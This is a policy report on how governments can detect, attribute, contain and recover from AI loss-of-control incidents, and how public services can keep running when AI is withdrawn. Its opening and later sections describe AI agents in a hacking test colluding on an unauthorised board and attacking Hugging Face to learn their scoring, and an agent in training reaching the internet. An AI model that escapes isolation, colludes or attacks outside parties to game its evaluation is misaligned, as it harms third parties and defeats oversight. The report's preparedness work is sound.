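Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers to download, had its systems attacked from 11 to 13 July 2026 and disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that a swarm of its own AI agents had probably carried out the attack, and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents had been taking a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined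 the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored.

The other incident involved access to the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. The Australian government received a report of it 84 days later, on 10 September.

### Detection

In most cases only the developer can see that an AI system is doing something it shouldn't. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that detection relies on developers' own monitoring and pre-release tests, with little checking by outsiders. A model may behave differently once people are using it than it did in tests, and copies of downloadable models can run with no monitoring.

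Wasil and colleagues wanted the US government to have its own sources of information about frontier AI developers. Officials would regularly interview the developers' employees, staff a hotline with people trained to recognise an AI emergency, and place auditors inside the companies, much like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. In their loss-of-control scenario, some employees believe a new system threatens national security but don't know which official to call.

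A hotline would have helped in July only if an OpenAI employee had already connected the company's agents with the attack. An auditor who could read the agents' messages might have done better. But the victim knew about the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, so a government's earliest warning could well come from a victim. An easy addition to the list would be for the national cyber agency to respond to reports of unusual attacks by asking every frontier developer whether any of its systems had contacted the target. If an agency had asked on 16 July and given developers a day to search their records, OpenAI might have found the connection three days earlier.

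Noticing trouble before an attack would be better still. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows the "indications and warning" method from intelligence agencies, whose analysts watch for agreed signs that a threat is developing. But Somani and colleagues report that there is no consensus on which AI abilities could lead to a loss of control or which warnings matter most. A cyber agency could start with crude signs, such as agents contacting systems outside their test, and revise them after each incident.

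### Notification

The 84 days in the Medicare case could have come from slow detection, slow reporting or both. A legal deadline would have helped only with slow reporting, because it starts when somebody discovers the incident. An organisation that took 81 days to discover the access and three to report it would have met even a 72-hour deadline. A government that receives a late report should therefore ask when the incident happened and when somebody first knew about it.

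Getting reports to other governments adds another delay. A developer in San Francisco sends its report to California's Office of Emergency Services, which may not know whom to contact in the Australian government. If the records of patients abroad are at risk, those patients can't take precautions until their own government hears about it. Each office that receives reports needs a list of its foreign counterparts and permission to share what it learns with them.

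The person on duty when the report arrives would also have to decide alone whether to wake a minister. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and the companies' safety frameworks take different approaches to escalation. A simple written rule could be to phone the crisis team whenever an AI system has acted against an outside organisation and its developer can't confirm that it has stopped.

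### Attribution

RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise shows how much the response to an AI emergency depends on knowing who caused it. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of the exercise, in which participants played the president's senior national security advisers. At the start, a cyber attack by an unknown attacker has disrupted vehicles, drones, and water and power systems across the United States and killed 26 people in Los Angeles.

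The participants wanted a different response to each possible attacker, and these responses ruled each other out. They regarded an attack by China as an act of war, and would have acted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. They wanted a broad coalition that included China against terrorists, and China's immediate help against a rogue AI, to lock down networks before the AI spread. A government that had mobilised its navy against China could hardly ask China for help a week later.

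In the exercise, a week passes before the organisers reveal that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible. In the real attack, OpenAI took nine days from the start to reach its finding, two days longer than in the exercise. Ministers should expect to spend the first week of an AI emergency without a reliable answer about who or what is responsible.

Participants also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them toward aggressive responses and disruptive preventive measures. They identified some steps worth taking whoever was responsible, including strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. A response plan could authorise these defensive steps for the first day and delay any action against a particular country until investigators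 had evidence.

These results come from a small and unusual group. Current or former US officials took 17 of the 50 places across the four runs, and 11 of those 17 were in a single run. Analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. The exercises are good evidence of what informed people would ask for, but weaker evidence of what a real cabinet would do.

The skills and records needed for attribution are mostly inside AI companies, so a developer may end up investigating itself. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published independent accounts of the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). That was 37 days after OpenAI's finding, which is reasonable for a careful investigation but too late for a minister deciding what to do that week. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI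 in the United States are the obvious bodies to send investigators on the first day. They would need agreements with developers that let them read an agent's records during an incident, which is different from access to test a model before release.

### Who decides in Britain?

In Britain, the department responsible for a risk, called the lead department, also leads the response. The Cabinet Office oversees the system through its COBR Directorate, named after the briefing rooms where ministers meet in a crisis. The government created the directorate in 2025 by merging its teams for long-term resilience and immediate crises.

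This arrangement suits floods and epidemics because everyone can see what kind of emergency they are. The attack on Hugging Face would have looked like an ordinary cyber attack for its first week. In Britain, that would have brought in the National Cyber Security Centre. POST, Parliament's research office for science and technology, says the centre leads the defence against cyber threats. After 20 July the attack would have looked like a loss of control, a risk that the science department lists on its own register. The government would then have had to change the lead body mid-response or leave in charge one that had never planned for the real problem.

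A better arrangement would put one body in charge of any suspected AI incident, whatever its cause. The COBR Directorate is a natural choice because it already coordinates departments and doesn't need to know the cause before it starts work. The cyber centre and the AI Security Institute would supply the expertise. A central team may know less about AI than the science department does, so the institute's staff would have to be involved from the start.

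In the summer of 2026, the UK Government still officially classed AI as a chronic risk. The Cabinet Office's report from that summer discusses AI under longer-term challenges, alongside the Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, and not among the risks expected in the coming months, such as heatwaves and high energy prices. This matters because the National Capabilities Assessment tests the state only against departments' worst-case scenarios for acute risks over the next two to five years. It therefore covers an AI emergency only as far as the emergency resembles a risk already on the list, such as a cyber attack on a power network. Criminals hacking with a stolen model would fit fairly well, but AI agents acting without anyone's instructions would fit badly.

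Officials will have a good opportunity to correct this. The Cabinet Office is reviewing how it assesses risks, including whether to use several scenarios for each, and plans to apply the results from 2027. A scenario based on the Hugging Face attack would be easy to defend because something like it has already happened. Independent panels are also due to examine the government's plans for crises that affect the whole country. One of them could ask who would lead the response if an AI developer reported on a Sunday that it had lost control of its agents.

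The lead departments and the risk register are older than Keir Starmer's government, which built on them with its Resilience Action Plan of July 2025. The next government, led by Andy Burnham, has kept the AI Security Institute, and his AI announcements in November 2026 don't appear to replace the lead departments, the risk register or the capabilities assessment. The chronic label may not last, since Burnham describes a sharp rise in AI-assisted attacks within a single month. His new cabinet committee on AI could involve the prime minister in an emergency from the start. But ministers could then take the same crisis to either the committee or COBR, so the government should decide in advance when the committee hands over to COBR.

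The American government has no equivalent for AI. Wasil and colleagues proposed an emergency unit that would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate departments and alert the president's national security advisers. They also wanted a clearer division of responsibility between agencies. Both ideas still make sense in late 2026, but the plan relied on the AI Safety Institute for much of the expertise, and the institute's successor, CAISI, is losing senior staff.

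Whoever decides will also need an adviser who can judge technical claims. In RAND's "Two Moonshots" exercise, described by Predd and colleagues, intelligence agencies report that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims to have reached it already and asks for the government's support. Across six runs, participants found they had to decide whether such claims were true before they could choose a policy. A minister without such an adviser would have to rely on the company's own account.

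### When should other countries be involved?

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding when a national incident needs an international response. Assessors apply the criteria in order and place the incident in one of three categories.

| Outcome | When it applies | What other countries do |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate | The incident meets a condition for immediate escalation, or it reaches severity level 4 and spreads across borders | Coordinate a response |
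| Alert | A near miss reveals a wider weakness, or the incident matters to other countries but is less severe | Share information or offer help |
| Discard | AI was not a cause, the incident is out of scope, or it meets none of the other criteria | Nothing |

By 20 July the Hugging Face attack would have deserved at least an alert, because it revealed a kind of failure that other developers' agents might share. But assessors begin by asking whether AI was a cause, and a few days earlier nobody knew. Someone who applied the criteria strictly then would have discarded the incident while the evidence was still fresh. The criteria would work better if assessors could answer "not yet known", keep the case open and ask developers to check their systems.

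Alerts only work between people who already know each other. Participants in all four runs of the Robot Insurgency exercise wanted a back channel to Beijing to be in place before the crisis. Chatham House also recommends diplomatic back channels, as well as networks that connect technical experts with one another and with policymakers. In September 2026 the United States announced an AI-incident channel with China, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Such a channel is of little use until both governments have practised using it.

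The two countries may find each other's plans familiar. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping called for China to set up technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) finds that the preventive phases of China's general emergency system closely match the safety policies of frontier developers, which combine tests for dangerous abilities with safeguards planned in advance. That similarity might help officials agree on what counts as a warning, but it doesn't help much with the response, because the companies' policies contain little detail on it.

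### The coordination gap

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that developers' policies generally set out when a company must strengthen its safeguards or hold back a model, but not how it would work with cloud companies, infrastructure operators and governments once something has gone wrong. This is partly because each company bears the cost of preparing for a shared emergency while society as a whole benefits, so each has an incentive to leave the work to others. Companies may also want to keep their plans vague, because a published plan limits what they can do later.

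Other fields have ways to deal with this problem. Countries must report certain disease outbreaks to the World Health Organization within a fixed time. Nuclear regulators share a standard scale for describing accidents, so they don't have to debate what counts as "serious" during an emergency. In the United States, a designated agency brings together the operators in each critical sector. Mengesha proposes a similar system for AI, called a "Scenario Response Registry". A public authority would write scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would then compare the plans and look for gaps.

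Suppose a company that hosts AI models suffers an unexplained attack. The host's plan might be to ask developers whether their agents were involved, while a developer's plan might begin only when its own monitoring raised an alarm. Each plan looks sensible alone, but neither makes anyone responsible for answering the host's question. Someone comparing the two plans would find this gap in minutes. These plans are invented, though the nine days in July suggest that some such gap existed.

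A company could easily file a plan that promises more than it would deliver. Mengesha suggests that companies might post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when the trigger in their own plan occurred, and that good plans could earn easier access to public computing power or government contracts. These incentives would require an authority capable of judging the plans, and probably a law.

The registry also leaves a harder problem unsolved. Publishing everyone's plans would tell companies how others will react to a given sign of danger, but not how close the danger is. Mengesha cites laboratory games about climate change in which players stop contributing to the common good when they face this kind of uncertainty about where the threshold for catastrophe lies. Comparing plans still seems worthwhile, because it depends much less on knowing the threshold. It could begin as a private exchange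 of notes between the cyber centre, a few developers and the largest cloud companies.

### Containment

Gruetzemacher (2026) divides the response to a loss of control into containing the threat and neutralising it. A government can succeed at one and fail at the other. If a model has copied itself to rented computers, cloud companies might block its accounts within hours, but investigators could search for months without knowing whether they had found every copy.

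The developer can act fastest, by stopping its agents and cancelling their passwords. If the system is running elsewhere, the cloud company can suspend the account. Beyond that, operators could disconnect a whole data centre, which would also cut off every other customer in it. Government acts last because it has to work through one of these companies.

Britain may lack the power to do even that. In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published 34 proposals, reported by TIME, to fill the gap. These would let ministers make technology companies share information and restrict public access to a model in an emergency. Companies would have to report serious security incidents, and officials would hold regular exercises. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* gives disruption of critical infrastructure and deliberate misuse as examples of the incidents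 the think tank has in mind. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the proposals, warns that officials relying on laws 20 or 50 years old may pull levers that are "not really attached to anything". The government is now reviewing the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, one of the main laws on emergencies, and could add some of these powers when it amends the act.

The think tank presents this as an alternative to regulating the models. Shaffer Shane expects dangerous models to be in wider use than he would like, and wants the government to be ready for the consequences. That may be realistic for a country with limited influence over American companies, but emergency powers are also weakest against companies abroad. A British order could stop the public in Britain from using a model, but it could not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they belonged to an American developer. If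 a model's files were already available to download, restricting the official version would mainly affect law-abiding users.

The RAND participants thought the US government had a poor ability to shut down particular robots, vehicles and industrial systems, and they didn't know which ones to disconnect first. Many of these machines come from foreign manufacturers. Some participants wanted physical shutdown switches, since an attacker who controls a machine might disable a software switch. Participants in two of the runs worried about security and civil rights, with good reason, since a switch that lets a government turn off every delivery van would also be an attractive target for the attacker.

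None of these measures is certain to work. Somani and colleagues warn that firewalls and malware detection may not be enough against an advanced system, and that containment could fail if the system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. Slow detection and notification therefore delay the response and also make containment harder. The response should begin with measures that officials can easily reverse, such as suspending an account for a day, because they can take these while they are still unsure.

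### Telling the public

Britain can already alert people quickly. In January 2026 the Cabinet Office sent two emergency alerts to about 500,000 people in Cornwall and the Isles of Scilly during a storm. People know what to do when they get a storm alert, but the RAND participants couldn't agree on what to ask of the public if a rogue AI had infected the country's machines. Some thought civilians might help by destroying dangerous devices. Others replied that people would make the damage worse by smashing equipment the country needed.

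A government can avoid some of this by preparing messages that tell people what to do and leave out the cause until it has evidence. "Do not use this service until noon tomorrow" is useful whether the attacker is a state, a criminal or a program. If officials had blamed a foreign government for the Hugging Face attack on 16 July, they would have had to retract the accusation within days, and people might not have believed their next statement.

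False information will compete with the official version, and AI now makes it easy to produce. Think Digital Partners' *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (2026) covers a report recommending that the government detect harmful content early and use chatbots to spread accurate information, and that AI companies show prominent warnings when users ask chatbots about a crisis in progress. The warnings are a sensible precaution, but depending on chatbots would be unwise if the emergency involved the model behind them. Officials will need another way to reach the public, such as broadcast radio, and a separate way to talk to each other. Participants in one run of a RAND exercise pointed out that a rogue AI could have compromised the ordinary telephone network.

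### Recovery

Recovery begins when operators can show that the attacker has gone and it is safe to reconnect. They will need clean backups and people who can check them. Services also need a way to keep running in the meantime, which hospitals and banks have to arrange long before an incident.

The developer must also decide when to resume the work that caused the problem. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The company chose when to stop and when to restart. Those choices may have been right, but a company that is losing ground to competitors every week has a strong reason to declare the problem solved, so somebody independent should check the fix before work resumes. An agreement that let the AI Security Institute or CAISI review the evidence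 before a restart would be a modest improvement, even if the company kept the final decision.

### What could be ready by December 2027?

Much of the plan consists of names, telephone numbers and agreements, which a government can put in place in months. The estimates below are judgements, and they assume that work starts in December 2026 and that the main developers cooperate.

| Step | Who would hold the capability | Ready within a year | Likely to take longer |
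|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Developers; cyber agency | A staffed hotline; a standing request that developers check their systems after an unexplained attack | Auditors inside companies; reliable warning signs |
| Notification | Cyber agency; the offices that receive reports | A list of foreign contacts; a rule for when to wake ministers | A national reporting law |
| Attribution | Evaluation institute, with the developer | Voluntary access to agents' records during an incident | A government team that can investigate without the developer's help |
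| Decision | COBR Directorate in Britain; an emergency unit in the United States | A named leader; approved steps for the first day | An AI scenario in the full risk assessment |
| Containment | Developer, cloud company, then government | Practised procedures for suspending accounts | Legal powers; physical shutdown switches |
| Public communication | Cabinet Office or its equivalent | Prepared messages | A secure network that doesn't rely on ordinary telephones |
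| Recovery | Service operators, developer, evaluation institute | An agreement on who reviews a repair before work resumes | Tested backups for every critical service |

Drills are the quickest way to find out whether these plans work. RAND's exercise takes two hours and ten to 16 people, who don't need to prepare, so a cabinet could try it in January. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has run hundreds of simulations. RAND describes a recent series in which 119 people took part in ten sessions about a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus. Britain's crisis training programme has taught more than 4,500 civil servants since 2023, and the Cabinet Office could add an AI incident to it.

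A discussion among officials can't test whether a developer answers its emergency number at night or how long it takes to search an agent's records. The companies' security teams have to take part to test these things, and the organisers should give at least some of them no warning. A government might run the two-hour exercise every few months and a longer one with the companies each year, and assign each failure to a named person to fix before the next exercise.

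Legal powers are the hardest part to speed up. POST notes that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was still at report stage in the House of Commons in May 2026 and had to continue into another session. A new law on AI emergencies could easily take as long. Until one is in force, ministers will depend on AI companies' consent, so they should get it in writing, with the name of someone at each company who has the authority to shut a system down.

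## How can essential services keep running when AI fails or is withdrawn?

When a company or a government shuts down a dangerous model, every hospital and benefits office that relies on it loses access to it. Continuity planning has to cover that case, as well as attackers using AI to break into a service and failures of AI systems inside the service. Those systems may stop working or give wrong answers that staff act on.

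### Who lost service in 2026?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. That Friday, the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that was available to selected partners. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It reportedly had 90 minutes to respond to the order (Key, 2026, *What Trump’s Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*). The government lifted the order 18 days later, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

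The disruption was small because Fable 5 had been available for only three days. Atlantic Council's *When the plug gets pulled* notes that few institutions depended on either model, and Anthropic's older models kept working throughout. Dagens' *Europe’s AI dream hits a US roadblock*, citing a Danish broadcaster, reports that European public authorities had already used the models, but it names none whose services stopped. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but Hindustan Times' *What Britain needs to do to grasp its big opportunities in AI* described it in June as locked out. The episode is strong evidence that access can vanish within hours, but we can learn little from it about what happens to a service that has relied on a model for years.

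Fable 5 also behaved slightly differently once access was restored. Anthropic had added a filter to block the technique that worried the government, and the filter rejects harmless requests more often during routine programming. An agency should therefore retest a restored model before using it again.

OpenAI's pause in September was a different kind of interruption. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that the company stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models after an agent in training reached the internet. It resumed on 1 October after 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it had resumed "internal inference", meaning its own use of the models, so customers probably kept their existing models. But they didn't get an expected upgrade,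 GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back because it "didn't quite meet the bar", its head of safety systems told Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The delay would have hurt any agency that had cut staff because it expected a better model.

Ordinary breakdowns are far more common. On 10 February, a shortage of computing capacity disrupted paid ChatGPT plans for about 105 minutes (OpenAI, 2026). On 25 July, a faulty update caused errors in ChatGPT, the programming tool Codex and the service that other software connects to, for 51 minutes and then another 34 (OpenAI, 2026). A benefits office could tolerate interruptions of this length, but an ambulance dispatcher could not.

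### Six measures against three disruptions

Planning starts with a list of every service that uses an AI model, who supplies the model and what stops without it. The list has to include contractors, because a department with no AI contract of its own may still pay a company that uses AI to process its letters. It should also include the supplier's own suppliers. During one OpenAI outage, the company was working on a fix with an infrastructure provider that it didn't name, according to BTW Media, so its customers could not have listed that provider without asking.

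Each service then needs a recovery target, which is the longest it can be down before people suffer serious harm. The table shows how the measures work against each disruption.

| Measure | Attackers use AI against the service | AI inside the service fails | Someone withdraws the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map of dependencies | Shows which systems an intruder could reach next | Shows which decisions to check again | Shows which services will stop |
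| Manual fallback | Needs records that staff can read offline | Works once staff have switched the model off | Works, but slowly |
| Second supplier | Little help while the network is down | Helps if the second model lacks the same fault | Helps unless one order covers both suppliers |
| Locally held model | Helps only on a separate network | Helps if it lacks the same fault | Nobody abroad can switch it off |
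| Staff who keep the skill | Run the service from paper or backups | Notice wrong answers | Handle urgent cases |
| Recovery target | Time to restore clean systems | Time to correct bad decisions | Time to switch to the fallback |

Cyberattacks are the hardest failures for a fallback to withstand because they can disable everything on the network at once. A second AI supplier would not have helped the hospital trusts that shut down their systems during the WannaCry attack. To keep treating patients during such an attack, a hospital needs recent patient records on paper or on a machine that the attacker can't reach.

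When a model gives wrong answers, the service still appears to be working, so staff may not notice for weeks. The RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) suggests limits that keep such errors small. If an agent tried to order thousands of parts instead of one, for example, a cap on orders per hour would stop it early. The paper also recommends giving each agent narrow permissions, a log of its actions and a switch to halt it. The log matters most during recovery, because without it nobody can tell which decisions the faulty model influenced.

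A backup model should come from a different company, because one company's models can fail together. OpenAI reports that several of its models failed for about 30 minutes in one outage because automated systems took many of the machines running them out of service at once. Switching to another model from the same company works when only one model has failed. In September, University of Colorado OIT's *Service Issue Reported* (2026) advised staff and students to do this. TechTarget's *Anthropic models' foreign national ban exposes AI dependency risks* advises companies to build systems that let them swap models quickly. A second contract is not enough for this, because instructions written for one model may work badly with another, so somebody has to test them beforehand.

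### A benefits agency loses its model

In this example, which uses invented figures, a benefits agency receives 4,000 new claims and changes of circumstances each working day. A model from an outside supplier reads the documents, summarises the case and drafts a decision, which a caseworker checks in 15 minutes. Without the model, each case takes an hour. The agency's 167 caseworkers each spend six hours a day on cases, or about 1,000 hours in total, which is just enough to handle the daily caseload with the model.

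If the model disappears on a Friday night, the agency can process only 1,000 cases on Monday. Already approved payments continue because they go through older software. The agency might set the following recovery targets.

| Work | Must resume within | Without the model |
|---|---|---|
| Payments already approved | No interruption | Payment software runs as usual |
| Claims from people with no money for food or rent | One day | Caseworkers decide by hand |
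| Decisions to cut or stop a payment | Two weeks | Payment continues until a person has checked the case |
| Other new claims | Two weeks | Second model, or a queue |
| Statistics and low-risk fraud checks | One month | Wait |

If a tenth of the cases are urgent, caseworkers can decide all 400 by hand and still have 600 hours for the rest. But if the model also sorted the post, they wouldn't know which of the 4,000 claims were urgent. Adding a question to the claim form about whether the applicant has money for the week would let ordinary software identify the urgent claims at almost no cost.

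Fable 5 was unavailable for 12 working days. If the agency lost its model for that long, its backlog would grow by 3,000 cases a day and reach 36,000. Once the model returned, the agency would again have just enough staff to handle each day's new cases. With 10 per cent overtime, it could also clear 400 old cases a day and finish the backlog in 90 working days. An outage of less than three weeks would therefore delay some claims by more than four months.

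| Fallback | Staff time per case | Cases a day | Backlog after 12 days | Working days to clear it | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 60 minutes | 1,000 | 36,000 | 90 | £0.3 million |
| Locally held model | 30 minutes | 2,000 | 24,000 | 60 | £1.5 million |
| Second supplier | 20 minutes | 3,000 | 12,000 | 30 | £0.4 million |

The manual fallback costs money because staff need regular practice to keep their skills. If every caseworker works without the model for one day a month, each loses three quarters of that day's output, or nine days' output a year. At £200 a day, this costs the agency £300,000 a year. For the second supplier, the agency pays for testing and a small contract, while the local model needs its own machines and engineers.

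All three measures together cost £2.2 million a year. The model saves the agency the work of about 500 caseworkers, worth £22 million a year, so full protection would take a tenth of the savings. A department that includes this cost when it first decides whether to buy the model will judge the model's value more accurately.

The agency might not buy much protection, though, if it considers only its own budget. Overtime to clear the whole backlog costs about £450,000 at time and a half, and a second supplier would cut that by £300,000. The second supplier costs £400,000 a year, so it would save the agency money only if the agency lost its model for 12 days more than once every nine months. But most of the harm falls on the people waiting for their money, and the agency's budget doesn't include that harm. Ministers should therefore set recovery targets for such services rather than let each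 agency choose its own.

A second supplier is the best value in this example, but if both suppliers are American, a single US government order could cut off both. A locally held model costs more but protects against that, and several agencies could share one to lower the cost for each. The UK government's science advisers have suggested exploring a publicly governed British model that public services could use, alongside continued access to the best foreign systems, according to Cyprus Mail's *UK urged to build domestic tech capabilities or lose AI sovereignty* (2026). Governments can also bargain for that access. The local model doesn't have to match the best one, as long as it can keep the queue manageable for a few weeks.

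### Adopt slowly or quickly?

Relying on AI carries risks, but Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap*, which is about the US federal government, argues that slow adoption is dangerous too. A government that falls far behind the private sector may be unable to respond to threats from AI or to oversee the companies that build it. It may then panic in a crisis and rush to adopt advanced systems without any staff who know their faults. But hasty adoption now could leave the government with unsafe systems, or ones that others can exploit to influence its decisions.

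Forethought recommends starting with measures that make adoption both easier and safer, such as hiring technical experts, modernising data systems and simplifying procurement. These also make it easier to leave a supplier, because an agency with well-organised data and its own engineers can switch models much faster than one that depends on a contractor for both. Forethought also suggests planning for two ways adoption could go wrong. If it is rushed, teams of experts should be ready to join the government at short notice. If the government has become largely ineffective, private or foreign alternatives could take over key functions. The second idea would worry many people, since a company that took over a public function in an emergency might not give it back.

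Some governments already depend on AI more than the public realises. In *The silent coup*, Dunn (2026) reports that British officials use foreign-built models to draft emails and summarise ministers' briefings, and that text from one has entered an act of parliament. Most of his interviewees were anonymous, so readers can't easily check the details. Losing these tools would be a nuisance, but officials can still do such work themselves. The danger grows as the people who know how to do the work leave. Dagens reports that Denmark expects AI to free at least 50 million hours of public-sector work by 2035, equal to about 30,000 full-time jobs. If those jobs disappear, the government can't refill them within a week of a supplier cutting off its AI.

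Suppose a better model cuts the benefits agency's staff time to five minutes a case, so that it needs only 56 caseworkers. If the model failed, they could decide only 336 cases a day by hand, fewer than the 400 urgent ones, and some of the people who most need help would be left waiting. A staff of 167 could still handle all the urgent cases. A sensible rule would be to adopt AI as fast as the agency likes but always keep enough trained caseworkers to decide the urgent cases by hand, which here means at least 67. The agency could test whether they can manage by switching the model off for a day every few months.

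British policy is still forming. In August the government ordered an urgent assessment of how losing access to new American models would affect the economy and cyber security, according to Fakti's *UK Urgently Assesses Economic Impact of Potential Loss of Access*, which relays the Financial Times. A hospital can't learn from an economy-wide estimate which of its systems would stop. An industry taskforce addressed particular services more directly in October, when it asked the government to require fallbacks in public services that rely on hosted frontier models, starting with healthcare, as ITPro's *A big tech taskforce has unveiled a blueprint for UK AI leadership* reports. Some of the taskforce's backers sell computing infrastructure and would profit from other parts of the plan, but the fallback proposal is sound.

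### Is resilience an advantage?

Jackson argues that fallbacks, which finance ministries tend to see as a cost, could give a country a competitive advantage. He expects AI accidents to become normal because people are adding unpredictable systems to networks that are already complex and tightly connected. AI's benefits minus the damage from accidents would then matter most over time. A country that gets advanced AI later but handles accidents better could overtake the one that got it first.

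He illustrates this with an imaginary runner-up whose costs from AI accidents are 5 per cent lower than the leader's. How soon the runner-up overtakes the leader depends on how large those costs are. In an invented example, both countries gain 100 a year from AI before accident costs, and the runner-up starts two years late. If accidents cost the leader 90 a year, the leader keeps 10 and the runner-up keeps 14.5, so the runner-up's total passes the leader's about six and a half years after the leader's start. If accidents cost the leader only 50 a year, the leader keeps 50 and the runner-up 52.5, and the runner-up doesn't overtake until year 42. If they cost the leader 102 a year, the leader loses 2 a year while the runner-up still keeps 3.1.

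The argument is therefore strong only if accidents consume most of AI's benefits. Jackson acknowledges that resilience matters less in the milder futures. His illustration also leaves out the cost of resilience. When accidents cost 90, the runner-up saves 4.5 a year, so a resilience programme that cost more than that would leave it worse off. He points out that countries that never joined the race to build advanced AI may find the investment easier to afford because they have no development costs to recover.

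An organisation's resilience also depends on the organisations around it, which makes resilience easy to underfund. Jackson recalls that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, people worried that a company might not protect itself if a careless neighbour could still bring it down. Similarly, a hospital may have less reason to invest in a fallback if its pharmacy supplier has none. Governments can fix this by setting a common standard for every organisation connected to an essential service.

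Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, reach a similar position from a different worry, which is that controlling who builds or uses a dangerous capability gets harder as more developers acquire it. They therefore want society to reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread. People can avoid a harmful use, defend against it or repair the damage. For a cyber attack on a benefits office, that might mean laws that deter the attacker, software fixes that block the attack, and backups that restore the payments. They propose this as a complement to controls on AI, since some harms would be too large to repair.

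This approach depends on having enough warning. Downloadable models catch up with the leading closed ones on cyber tasks in four to seven months. In that time, a hospital can repair known flaws, but it can't replace all its old equipment.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues for resilience on grounds that people who doubt advanced AI is close can accept. They expect AI to change society over decades, because organisations take a long time to adopt and adapt to new technology. They prefer resilience to restricting who can build powerful AI, because they think restrictions would be hard to enforce and would probably concentrate power in a few companies, whose failures would then affect everyone. Much of what they recommend, such as better cyber defences, would also help if AI advanced faster than they expect.

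What a government should do first depends on how much time it has. If change takes decades, it can replace old systems as they wear out and learn from small accidents. If advanced AI arrives by 2029, the government has to start with tasks it can finish in months: mapping what each service depends on, keeping records offline and practising work without the model.

### Cyber defence, biological defence and displaced workers

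Some protections have to be in place all the time because nobody can assemble them during an emergency. Of these, cyber defence has the strongest evidence for more spending, because the AI Security Institute has already measured how quickly models are improving at cyber attacks. In April 2026, Liz Kendall, then business secretary, cited the institute's findings on Anthropic's Mythos when she asked British companies to plan and rehearse their response to an attack, according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*.

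An organisation can rehearse within weeks and move its most important backups offline within months, but replacing software that nobody maintains can take years. DSIT's *Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026) sets measurable objectives for government bodies, so it should at least be clear which ones are falling behind. Attackers can use AI to find software flaws, but so can the people who repair them. The repairs only protect organisations that install them, and a small council with two technicians may take months to do so.

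It is still uncertain how much AI would help someone to make a biological weapon, but most spending on biological defence is worthwhile whatever AI can do, because natural pandemics happen anyway. The useful measures are early detection in hospitals and sewage, laboratories that can expand testing, stocks of protective equipment, and checks by companies that make DNA to order. A government can buy equipment in months if there is no worldwide shortage, but building laboratories and training their staff takes years. Britain's biological strategy allows five years for its medium-term commitments. Vaccines come too late for the first wave. Britain's first Covid-19 vaccine was developed exceptionally fast, yet it was approved in December 2020, 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome.

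Displaced workers' need for support is the least certain and its timing the hardest to judge, but the harm from losing a job can last. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) found that long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who left struggling firms were still earning about 25 per cent less several years later.

Governments can start income support quickly if they already have the systems to deliver it. Britain announced its pandemic furlough scheme on 20 March 2020 and opened it a month later, using payroll records that the tax authority already held. The scheme paid most of the wages of people whose employers had no work for them. Furlough suits jobs that will come back, but many jobs lost to AI would not. Retraining takes longer, and a government can't be sure which skills will still be in demand when a two-year course ends. On a short timeline, a ministry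 would do better to make sure it can pay people quickly, and to fund training in stages as employment figures show where the losses are.

A sudden wave of layoffs would also test the benefits agency. In the second half of March 2020, about 950,000 people in Britain claimed Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, roughly ten times the usual number. An agency that had replaced most of its caseworkers with a model could probably handle such a surge better than one that hadn't, as long as its supplier could provide enough capacity. If the model failed in the same month, the agency would have ten times the claims and a quarter of the staff it once needed for a normal day. Its recovery plan should allow for a surge in claims, because AI could also cause the layoffs that lead to one.

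## What can a country without frontier developers do?

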